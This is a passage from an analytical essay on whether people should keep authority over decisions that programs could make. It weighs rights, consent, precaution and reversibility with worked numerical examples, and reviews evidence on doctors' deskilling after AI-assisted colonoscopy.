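Someone could give up on the value of existing practices and argue instead that people have a right to have a human being decide their case. European data protection law comes close to such a right. In his 2020 article *A Right to a Human Decision*, Aziz Huq considers four grounds for a general right and finds them all too weak:

1. Human decisions might be more accurate across the whole population.
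2. The person concerned might need to take part in the decision and hear the reasons for it.
3. A machine might fail to reason properly, or to treat the person as an individual.
4. Machine decisions might have bad effects on everybody else.

The first argument depends on the facts, and machines are sometimes more accurate than people. The second and third describe an ideal that human officials often miss. Someone who receives a form letter gets no real reasons, and an official with eight minutes per file also sorts people into types. The fourth may justify regulation, but harm to third parties is an odd basis for a right that belongs to the person whose case it is. Huq would mostly address worries about fairness, privacy and discrimination with a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision", which is roughly a right to go to court if the machine didn't meet proper standards.

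His case is strongest where a correct answer exists before anyone decides, such as how much a claimant earned in March. It is weaker where the decision is partly a choice about what matters, such as whether a prisoner deserves mercy. A program could predict what a judge would say, but it would not be showing mercy by doing so. A right to a human decision limited to such cases could survive his criticism.

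Even a general right wouldn't protect a past level of human control, because it would belong to the people whom decisions affect, and they could choose not to use it. If 5 per cent of claimants asked for a person, the office would need staff for 5,000 cases. If 95 per cent asked, it would need more staff than it had before the program. The right also gives caseworkers no claim of their own, so they couldn't object if every claimant preferred the machine.

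### Consent

On another view, taking authority away from people without their consent is wrong, however good the replacement. John Locke argued in the seventeenth century that a legislature may not transfer its lawmaking power to anyone else, because it held that power only in trust for the people.

On Locke's reasoning, the consent that matters comes from the public, usually through its representatives. The people who hold the power now do not always have to agree. When Congress stopped officials in the American South from turning away black voters in 1965, it rightly did not wait for those officials' consent. Caseworkers also hold their authority for other people's benefit, so they should have a say but not a veto.

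This argument is for keeping a procedure, whatever level of human control results. A parliament that understands what it is doing could vote to let a program decide 80 per cent of benefit claims, or none of them, and meet the requirement either way. Robodebt did not meet it because the cabinet proposal never mentioned income averaging.

Consent is also harder to get than it looks, because people can agree to every step without agreeing to the result. Suppose each patient in a town finds it more convenient to ask a program than to visit the doctor, until the doctor's practice closes for lack of patients. Each patient chose freely to use the program, but nobody asked the town whether it wanted to lose its doctor.

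If an agency has already removed people's authority without asking, there is a case for restoring the old arrangement before holding a vote, just as a stolen bicycle should be returned before its owner decides whether to sell it. But returning a bicycle usually hurts no one, whereas restoring an inaccurate system would harm claimants in the meantime. It may be better to hold the vote at once and make sure that going back is a real option.

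People can't easily consent to give up the power to give or refuse consent in future. John Stuart Mill argued similarly that freedom doesn't include the freedom to sell oneself into slavery. This sets a minimum for human authority as a whole, and gradual disempowerment would violate it. But the minimum could be far below the authority people had in any particular year.

### Courts and neutral baselines

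If authority must not change hands without consent, whoever has it now keeps it by default, whether or not they ever had a good claim to it. American judges once gave similar protection to the existing distribution of wealth. In *Lochner v. New York* (1905), the Supreme Court struck down a law that limited bakers to ten hours of work a day and sixty a week, because it interfered with the freedom of bakers and their employers to make contracts.

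Critics usually say the judges interfered too much with elected lawmakers. In his 1987 article *Lochner's Legacy*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein argues that their deeper mistake was to treat the distribution of wealth and rights under the common law (the rules of property and contract that judges had built up over centuries) as a natural baseline. They saw a law that left this distribution alone as neutral and one that changed it as taking sides. But the common law was itself a set of government decisions, and a baker's bargaining power depended on it.

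In 1937 the US Supreme Court upheld a minimum wage for women and called the gap between low pay and the cost of living a subsidy for unscrupulous employers. Someone who took low wages as the neutral starting point would have said that the new law made employers subsidise workers. Sunstein thinks the Court continued to make the mistake of treating existing conditions as neutral in later cases, including a 1976 decision that struck down limits on campaign spending. He thinks the Court treated existing differences in wealth in that case as if the government had played no part in creating them.

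The law professor David Bernstein disputed this history in a 2003 reply, *Lochner's Legacy's Legacy*. He pointed out that the Court of that period upheld many laws that overrode the common law, such as those making employers compensate injured workers. Sunstein may therefore be wrong about the judges' motives, but his point about baselines doesn't depend on them, because the common law was a human creation whatever the judges thought of it.

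Past levels of human authority also came from earlier choices. The Polish caseworkers' discretion came from a law and a small budget. Doctors decide who gets a prescription because licensing laws stop other people from doing so. A government that preserves these arrangements is continuing those choices and should be able to defend them.

This helps the other side no more than it helps defenders of the past. A company can hand decisions to a program only because the law of property, employment and liability allows it to. Letting companies automate whatever they like until someone proves that it does harm is therefore also a choice, though some people who favor it may think of it as leaving things alone. In 1928 the Supreme Court considered a Virginia law under which the state cut down cedar trees to protect apple orchards from a disease. The Court said that doing nothing and letting the orchards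 suffer would have been "none the less a choice".

Governments still need defaults, because nobody can constantly justify every arrangement anew. Sunstein's argument implies only that a default needs a better justification than having come first. One good reason is that the burden of proof should fall on whoever has the evidence. A company that sells a decision program usually has the best records of the program's mistakes, so an agency could reasonably require the company to show that it works. The same reason would apply equally in an office where software had made the decisions for twenty years.

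## Precaution and reversibility as reasons for a default

An arrangement can be justified as the default on the grounds that mistakes in one direction are worse than mistakes in the other, but not merely because it came first. People who want humans to keep deciding defend the claim that mistakes are unequal in two ways. Some argue from precaution that, because nobody knows how likely a disaster is, society should choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Others argue from irreversibility that people can still hand over authority later if they keep it now, but may never get it back after handing it over. The argument from irreversibility is much stronger.

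### Avoiding the worst outcome

Precaution became a legal principle mainly through environmental policy. In the Rio Declaration of 1992, governments agreed that where there is a threat of serious or irreversible damage, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against it. This mild version of the principle would let a government restrict a decision program before anyone had proved it harmful. It wouldn't make the old level of human control the default, because the most cost-effective restrictions might leave people with more authority than they used to have, or much less.

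The 1998 Wingspread Statement, written by a group of scientists, lawyers and activists, went further by putting the burden of proof on whoever proposes a risky activity. This creates a default, but which option is the default depends on what counts as the activity. If a program has decided an office's claims for ten years, the person proposing something risky could be the one who wants to switch it off.

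The most demanding version of precaution is maximin, the rule of choosing the option with the least bad worst outcome, however unlikely that outcome is. Someone who followed it strictly would never cross a busy road to have lunch with a friend. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner argued in 2006 that the rule makes sense only under three conditions, which he took from John Rawls. People must have no reliable probabilities, care little about doing better than the minimum they can guarantee, and face outcomes they could not accept if they chose any other option. Gardiner added that these outcomes must be realistic.

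The permanent loss of human influence over institutions would meet some of these conditions. Most people would find it unacceptable, and nobody can say reliably how likely it is. But the condition that people care little about the possible gains is probably not met, since those gains might include cures for common diseases. Even if every condition held, maximin would only justify refusing a permanent handover. It wouldn't show that Polish caseworkers should have as much discretion over training places as they had in 2013, because losing some of that discretion is far from catastrophic.

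### Harm on both sides

Cass Sunstein, who criticised judges for treating existing conditions as neutral, made a related objection to precaution in his 2005 book *Laws of Fear*. He argued that the stronger versions of the precautionary principle forbid every option, including doing nothing. Keeping a new drug off the market until it is certainly safe protects some patients from side effects, but others may die without it. Sunstein thought the principle seems to give clear advice only because people ignore some of the risks. They do this partly because of loss aversion, which makes them notice what a new technology might take from them more readily than what they miss by not having it.

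Refusing to automate can also harm people, as Lobel argues. Suppose that staff on an emergency line take four minutes to work out how urgent a call is, while a program takes 30 seconds but might fail in a way nobody has foreseen. The worst outcome of either choice is that many callers die, so maximin can't decide between them, and someone has to estimate how likely each outcome is.

Uncertainty alone favours neither side, as Bostrom and Ord said about enhancing intelligence. They add that people may overlook this because bad outcomes can be easier to imagine vividly than good ones. The same point applies equally to an enthusiast who thinks unknown benefits are a reason to hand decisions over. Both sides have to say which harms they expect and roughly how likely those harms are, rather than argue from uncertainty alone.

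Sunstein later accepted a narrower kind of precaution, against harms that are both catastrophic and irreversible. When nobody knows which of two options will turn out better, a reversible option still has an advantage over an irreversible one, because people can undo it if it proves to be a mistake.

### A choice over two periods

The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher worked this idea out in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), and the French economist Claude Henry published a similar result that year. Fisher gives a simple version in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* (1997). An owner can develop a piece of wild land now, later or never, and the development is irreversible. The future value of the wild land is unknown now but will be clear by the time he could develop it later. Waiting lets him use that information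 in his decision, which he can't do if he has already developed the land.

The same reasoning applies to handing a type of decision over to a program. Suppose that delegation gains an office 10 units in each period, compared with letting people decide. There is a 20 per cent chance that it proves harmful in the second period, in which case it costs 60 units in that period instead of gaining 10. (The numbers are invented, and a unit counts the same in both periods.)

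| What the office does | Calculation | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Delegates now, for good | 10 + 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 60 | 6 |
| Waits, finds out whether delegation is harmful, then decides | 0.8 × 10 | 8 |
| Delegates now and can undo it for 5 | 10 + 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 5 | 17 |
| Never delegates | 0 | 0 |

If the office has to choose between delegating for good and never delegating, it should delegate, but if it can also wait and learn, waiting is better. This holds even if the office has no dislike of risk, because the table compares only averages. Fisher makes the same point about the original model.

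Waiting costs the office the first period's gain, which is 10, and saves it an expected loss of 12. More generally, if delegation gains $b$ in each period and has a probability $p$ of causing a loss of $L$ in the second, waiting is better than delegating for good when

$$pL > b.$$

So irreversibility doesn't always make waiting the right choice. If the probability of harm were 10 per cent, delegating permanently would be worth 13 and waiting 9.

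### Two measures of the value of waiting

Quasi-option value is the extra value of keeping a choice open when useful information will arrive before someone has to make it. In Fisher's version, it is the value of waiting with the information minus the value of waiting without it. An office that waited and learned nothing would still face a 20 per cent risk in the second period, so delegating then would be worth 8 − 12 = −4. The office would never delegate and would get 0. Waiting with the information is worth 8, so the quasi-option value is 8 − 0 = 8.

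The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in a guide to cost-benefit analysis, prefers a different definition, which compares waiting with the best choice the office could make if it had to commit at once. Waiting is worth 8 and the best immediate commitment, delegating for good, is worth 6, so the quasi-option value is only 8 − 6 = 2. This is the most the office should give up for the chance to wait.

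Fisher argued that his measure is equivalent to the one in investment theory, which is how much a firm gains from being able to postpone building a factory. In this example, though, Fisher's measure is 8 and the investment measure is 2. Traeger (2014), in *On option values in environmental and resource economics*, explains the difference. Fisher's measure is the value of learning for someone who has already decided to preserve the land, while the investment measure also takes account of what that person gives up by preserving it. The investment measure is therefore more useful to an office still deciding whether to wait.

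Neither measure has to be large. The OECD chapter describes a study of Costa Rican forests in which quasi-option value justified some extra conservation but mattered much less than ordinary questions about what the forests were worth. In many offices, too, the accuracy of the staff and the program may matter more than the value of waiting.

### When only use reveals the harm

The office gains from waiting only if it learns something in the meantime. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman 2023) models a new technology that may turn out to be disastrous, after which some industries that adopted it cannot switch back. In the model, the passage of time is itself informative, because each year without a disaster makes one less likely. If half of the remaining harmful programs came to light every five years, a 20 per cent suspicion that a program is harmful would fall to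 about 11 per cent after five quiet years and about 6 per cent after ten. The best policy in the model is therefore to adopt the technology slowly at first, starting in the industries where it could do least damage, and to speed up as confidence grows.

Acemoglu and Lensman say they assumed this kind of learning mostly for simplicity. The assumption fits a program that researchers can test on old cases or that other countries already use. It fits less well when the harm comes from how people respond to the program. For example, claimants may learn which answers a benefits program rewards, and no laboratory test can show this before the program is in use.

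If only use reveals the harm, waiting is worth 0 in the two-period example, while delegating for good is still worth 6. Gans (2024) models this possibility in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*. If the technology is harmful, it does damage from the start, and the chance of noticing the damage rises with the scale of use. He finds that if people can undo the adoption, the need to learn is a reason to adopt faster, even for some people who expect the technology to do more harm than good. With the numbers above, using a program expected to do more harm than good for one period would lose 4 units on average. But it would show whether the program was safe, which makes the second period worth 8, so trying it is worth 4 overall.

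When adoption can't be reversed, Gans's answer depends on what people would do if they could learn nothing. Optimists should move more slowly, and pessimists may still have reason to adopt a little to learn. Economic Policy's *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence* reports that he considers misinformation, disruption to education and job losses hard to assess without real use. He may be right, but his result also assumes that someone will notice the harm and act on it. Despite the lawyers' early warning, Robodebt ran on a large scale for about three years before the government stopped relying on averages alone.

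A trial is often better than either waiting or delegating everything. Suppose the office permanently hands over a tenth of its cases, enough to reveal any harm before the second period. The trial gains 1 unit at first. After that, the chance that delegation is safe adds 8 to the expected gain, and the chance that it isn't subtracts 1.2 for losses on the trial cases, which makes 7.8 in total. That is nearly as good as learning whether delegation is safe without using the system at all. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, similarly propose that regulators first decide whether to allow immediate release or require a limited trial, then use the trial's results to decide whether to release or withdraw the system. However, a small trial may miss problems that appear only when everyone uses the system.

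### The power to go back

In the two-period example, an office that delegates everything at once but can undo it for 5 units is better off than one that keeps every decision with people while it waits. The argument from irreversibility therefore supports preserving the ability to go back rather than the old level of human authority. It is also worth using resources to keep that ability, since an office that used 3 units to keep its staff trained and its old procedures in working order would still end up with 14.

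An office can also keep the old level of human control on paper while its staff lose the ability to exercise it. Staff who sign every decision but no longer know how to make one without the program would have to stop work if it failed.

The argument from irreversibility favours whatever level of human control exists at the time of the choice, even if that level has already fallen. Suppose budget cuts several years ago reduced the share of an office's cases that people decide from 80 to 50 per cent, and the office is now considering a permanent contract that would reduce it to 20 per cent. Irreversibility counts against signing the contract, but it gives no reason to return to 80 per cent. It would even count against a law permanently reserving 80 per cent of cases for people, since that would also be hard to undo, though not against a two-year trial at 80 per cent.

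Waiting may have irreversible effects too. The OECD chapter makes this point about climate policy, where money spent on cutting emissions may be impossible to recover, but the damage to the climate if governments delay may also be irreversible. Similarly, a patient may die because a hospital waited for better evidence. A decision about whether to wait should therefore take into account the irreversible losses from both acting and waiting.

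### When the argument supports going back to an earlier level

Irreversibility can be a reason to restore some human authority if restoring it will soon be impossible. Suppose the office has already delegated every case, and its last experienced caseworkers are about to retire. If it does nothing, it will be unable to take the decisions back later, so its position is worth 6, the same as if it had delegated permanently. If it takes back every case now at a cost of 5 and delegates again only once it knows that this is safe, its position is worth 8 − 5 = 3. Full restoration would make sense only if it cost less than 8 − 6 = 2, which is the quasi-option value under the OECD definition.

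The office has a better option. It could pay 1 unit to give a few caseworkers enough varied cases to stay in practice and train their successors. If it could then undo the delegation later for 5, its position would be worth

$$10 - 1 + 0.8 \times 10 - 0.2 \times 5 = 16.$$

So the argument supports restoring only as much human authority as people need to be able to return to human control. In the larger invented office, where handling 10 per cent of cases would keep up the skills of 20 caseworkers, that would be a reason to raise the human share from zero to 10 per cent, but not to 80 per cent.

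A full return to past levels of human control is easier to justify when keeping a small share of the work in human hands can't preserve what people need. If a parliament had handed all its lawmaking to a program, passing one law in ten itself to stay in practice would not be enough, because its power to take back the rest would depend on whoever controlled the program. The case for a full return also gets stronger as the possible harm grows. If a harmful program did 600 units of damage instead of 60, doing nothing would be worth −102, so even a burdensome restoration would be better.

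### Whether doctors lose their skills

Whether people can go back depends partly on whether they can still do the work. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to check the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Programs can now mark suspicious spots on the screen. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced such a program in late 2021. The centres used the program on some days and not on others, so the researchers could see how doctors performed without it.

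The researchers compared examinations done without the program in the three months before its introduction with those in the three months after, leaving out each centre's first 100 examinations while doctors got used to it. Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. They found at least one adenoma in 28.4 per cent of 795 patients before the program arrived and in 22.4 per cent of 648 patients afterwards. The fall of 6 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5) was statistically significant, and remained so after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex.

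Budzyń and colleagues suggest that doctors came to rely on the program and became less motivated and focused without it. They cite an experiment in which people's eyes moved around the screen less when a program was helping them. But this was a before-and-after comparison, and other things had changed:

- The number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382, mainly because Poland suspended its screening programme and the centres took more patients from their waiting lists. Busier doctors may have hurried, and the researchers had no data on how long they spent looking.
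- The two centres with the highest detection rates at the start saw the largest falls, as one would expect if those rates had been partly luck.
- Doctors found about as many *advanced* adenomas per examination as before, and they found cancer in eight patients after the change compared with six before it.

A Stanford gastroenterologist adds in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Zhou, 2025) that the paper doesn't make clear whether the later patients examined without the program were chosen at random. Differences between the two groups may therefore explain some of the fall.

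A newer Norwegian trial is closer to a test of going back, because its doctors stopped using the program altogether. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each doctor worked without the program, then with it, then without it again. The researchers counted the share of patients in whom doctors found at least one polyp (a growth that may or may not be an adenoma) of 5 millimetres or more:

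| Doctors | Before the program | With the program | After its removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group did significantly better or worse after losing the program than before getting it. Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Polish doctors were still using their program on other days, so their loss of skill may have been temporary.

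That would be good news for anyone who wants to keep the option of going back, but the trial leaves room for doubt. The experienced doctors found no more polyps with the program than without it, so they may never have relied on it. Some of the less experienced doctors did very few examinations after the program was removed, and all of them had more practice by then, which could hide a loss of skill. For the experienced group, the results are compatible with anything from a fall of about a quarter to a rise of about an eighth in the odds of finding a polyp.

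People who learn their work with a program might be more dependent on it, or might learn better. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) reports that doctors who trained with one later performed better, but the study included only six doctors. The 2026 review *Augmentation or erosion?* found direct evidence of skill loss among clinicians in only one study, the Polish one. Yuichi Mori, who worked on both the Polish and the Norwegian research, told Scientific American that there was no established remedy.

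In all these studies, the doctor still examined the patient and decided what to remove. Any loss after a few months of help is weak evidence about a benefits office where nobody has decided a claim for ten years. Such an office might have to train new staff from scratch, perhaps with nobody to teach them.

Some skills are easier to relearn than others. After campaigners showed that Dutch voting machines were vulnerable to tampering, the Netherlands returned to paper ballots in 2008. Volunteers can learn to count paper ballots in an evening, whereas a doctor needs years to learn to recognise a disease. Reversibility therefore has to be judged separately for each kind of decision.

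### Competition and dependence

An organisation may be unable to return to human control even if its staff still have the skills. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) expect companies that keep strict human oversight to fall behind rivals that give it up. A company can copy a program and run it all day, but each human expert takes years to train. They also describe "anticipatory disinvestment", in which people stop learning a skill because they expect a program to take over. A student who thinks programs will soon read all X-rays may decide not to become a radiologist, so hospitals could run short of radiologists before the programs are good enough.

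Competition can also make going back expensive for one firm acting alone but cheap when all firms do it together. Suppose a firm's program does 60 units of harm a year, 50 of which fall on other people. If the firm goes back to purely human decisions while its rivals do not, it saves 10 units but loses 20 units of business to them. It will therefore keep the program, although society as a whole would gain if it stopped. If a law made all its rivals go back at the same time, the cost to each firm might fall to 5, and the firm would gain by going back. Acemoglu and Lensman similarly find that firms adopt a risky technology too quickly when they bear only part of the damage.

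These arguments are based on incentives, not on observations of a whole economy that tried to go back and failed. They are also weaker for public offices, which have no rivals to take their customers. A government can become dependent in other ways, for instance if it no longer employs anyone who understands its rules well enough to apply them without the program. Given time and money, it could recover by hiring and training people.

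People can hand over decisions without losing the power to take them back. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* makes this distinction for humanity as a whole. People who delegate a great deal may still have effective rights to decide, other systems they could use, and institutions that can change the arrangement. Permanent disempowerment also requires the loss of every realistic way to restore human influence.

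How confident people need to be that a way back exists depends on how bad the harm could be. Suppose that the office delegates now and has a probability $q$ of being able to undo it for 5, and that otherwise it must bear a loss of $L$ if delegation proves harmful. Its expected value is

$$18 - 0.2\,\bigl(5q + (1-q)L\bigr).$$

With a loss of 60, the chance of being able to go back must be more than about 18 per cent for delegating now to be better than waiting and learning. With a loss of 600, it must be more than about 92 per cent. A benefits office that can compensate people for its mistakes may reasonably accept some doubt about whether it could go back, but a country considering letting a program command its army should accept very little.

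### The cost of delay

Zhou describes a review of 44 randomised trials with more than 36,000 patients, in which doctors found adenomas in 44.7 per cent of patients with a program's help and 36.7 per cent without it. If a hospital that does 5,000 colonoscopies a year would get the same benefit, waiting a year means its doctors find adenomas in about 400 fewer patients. Many of those growths would never become cancer, and the American Gastroenterological Association made no recommendation for or against the programs because it was very uncertain about their effect on cancer and deaths. Even so, waiting would probably do some harm.

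Going back may do less harm. Suppose that the hospital adopts the program and later switches it off, and that its adenoma detection rate is then 6 percentage points lower, as in Poland, for three months until its doctors recover. It would miss adenomas in about 75 patients. If the doctors never recovered, it would miss adenomas in 300 patients every year. The duration of any loss of skill therefore matters as much as its size, and researchers know much less about the duration.

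The benefits of a program also vary between hospitals. Budzyń and colleagues found that even with the program, doctors detected adenomas in 25.3 per cent of patients, no better than before its introduction. At Zhou's hospital, a three-month trial of a program showed no significant benefit, and the hospital stopped using it. The trial gave the hospital information it could not have got by waiting, and going back was apparently easy.

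In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, faster improvement in a technology can be a reason to adopt it more slowly. Its possible harms grow with its abilities, and a short delay loses only a small part of a very large future benefit. But the model adds up everyone's gains and losses as if they belonged to a single household. A patient whose cancer goes unnoticed this year gets no share of the benefits that arrive in twenty years, so a delay that is good for society on average may still be very bad for some people.

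Hospitals and offices can often avoid choosing between a long delay and a permanent handover by using a program on most days and switching it off on others. This may not be enough to preserve people's skills, since the Polish doctors worked without the program in nearly half of their examinations and still seemed to get worse. But the days without it made the change noticeable. If the hospital with 5,000 colonoscopies switched its program off on one day in ten, it would miss an adenoma in about 40 patients a year, a tenth as many as it would miss by waiting, and it would learn how well its doctors work without the program.
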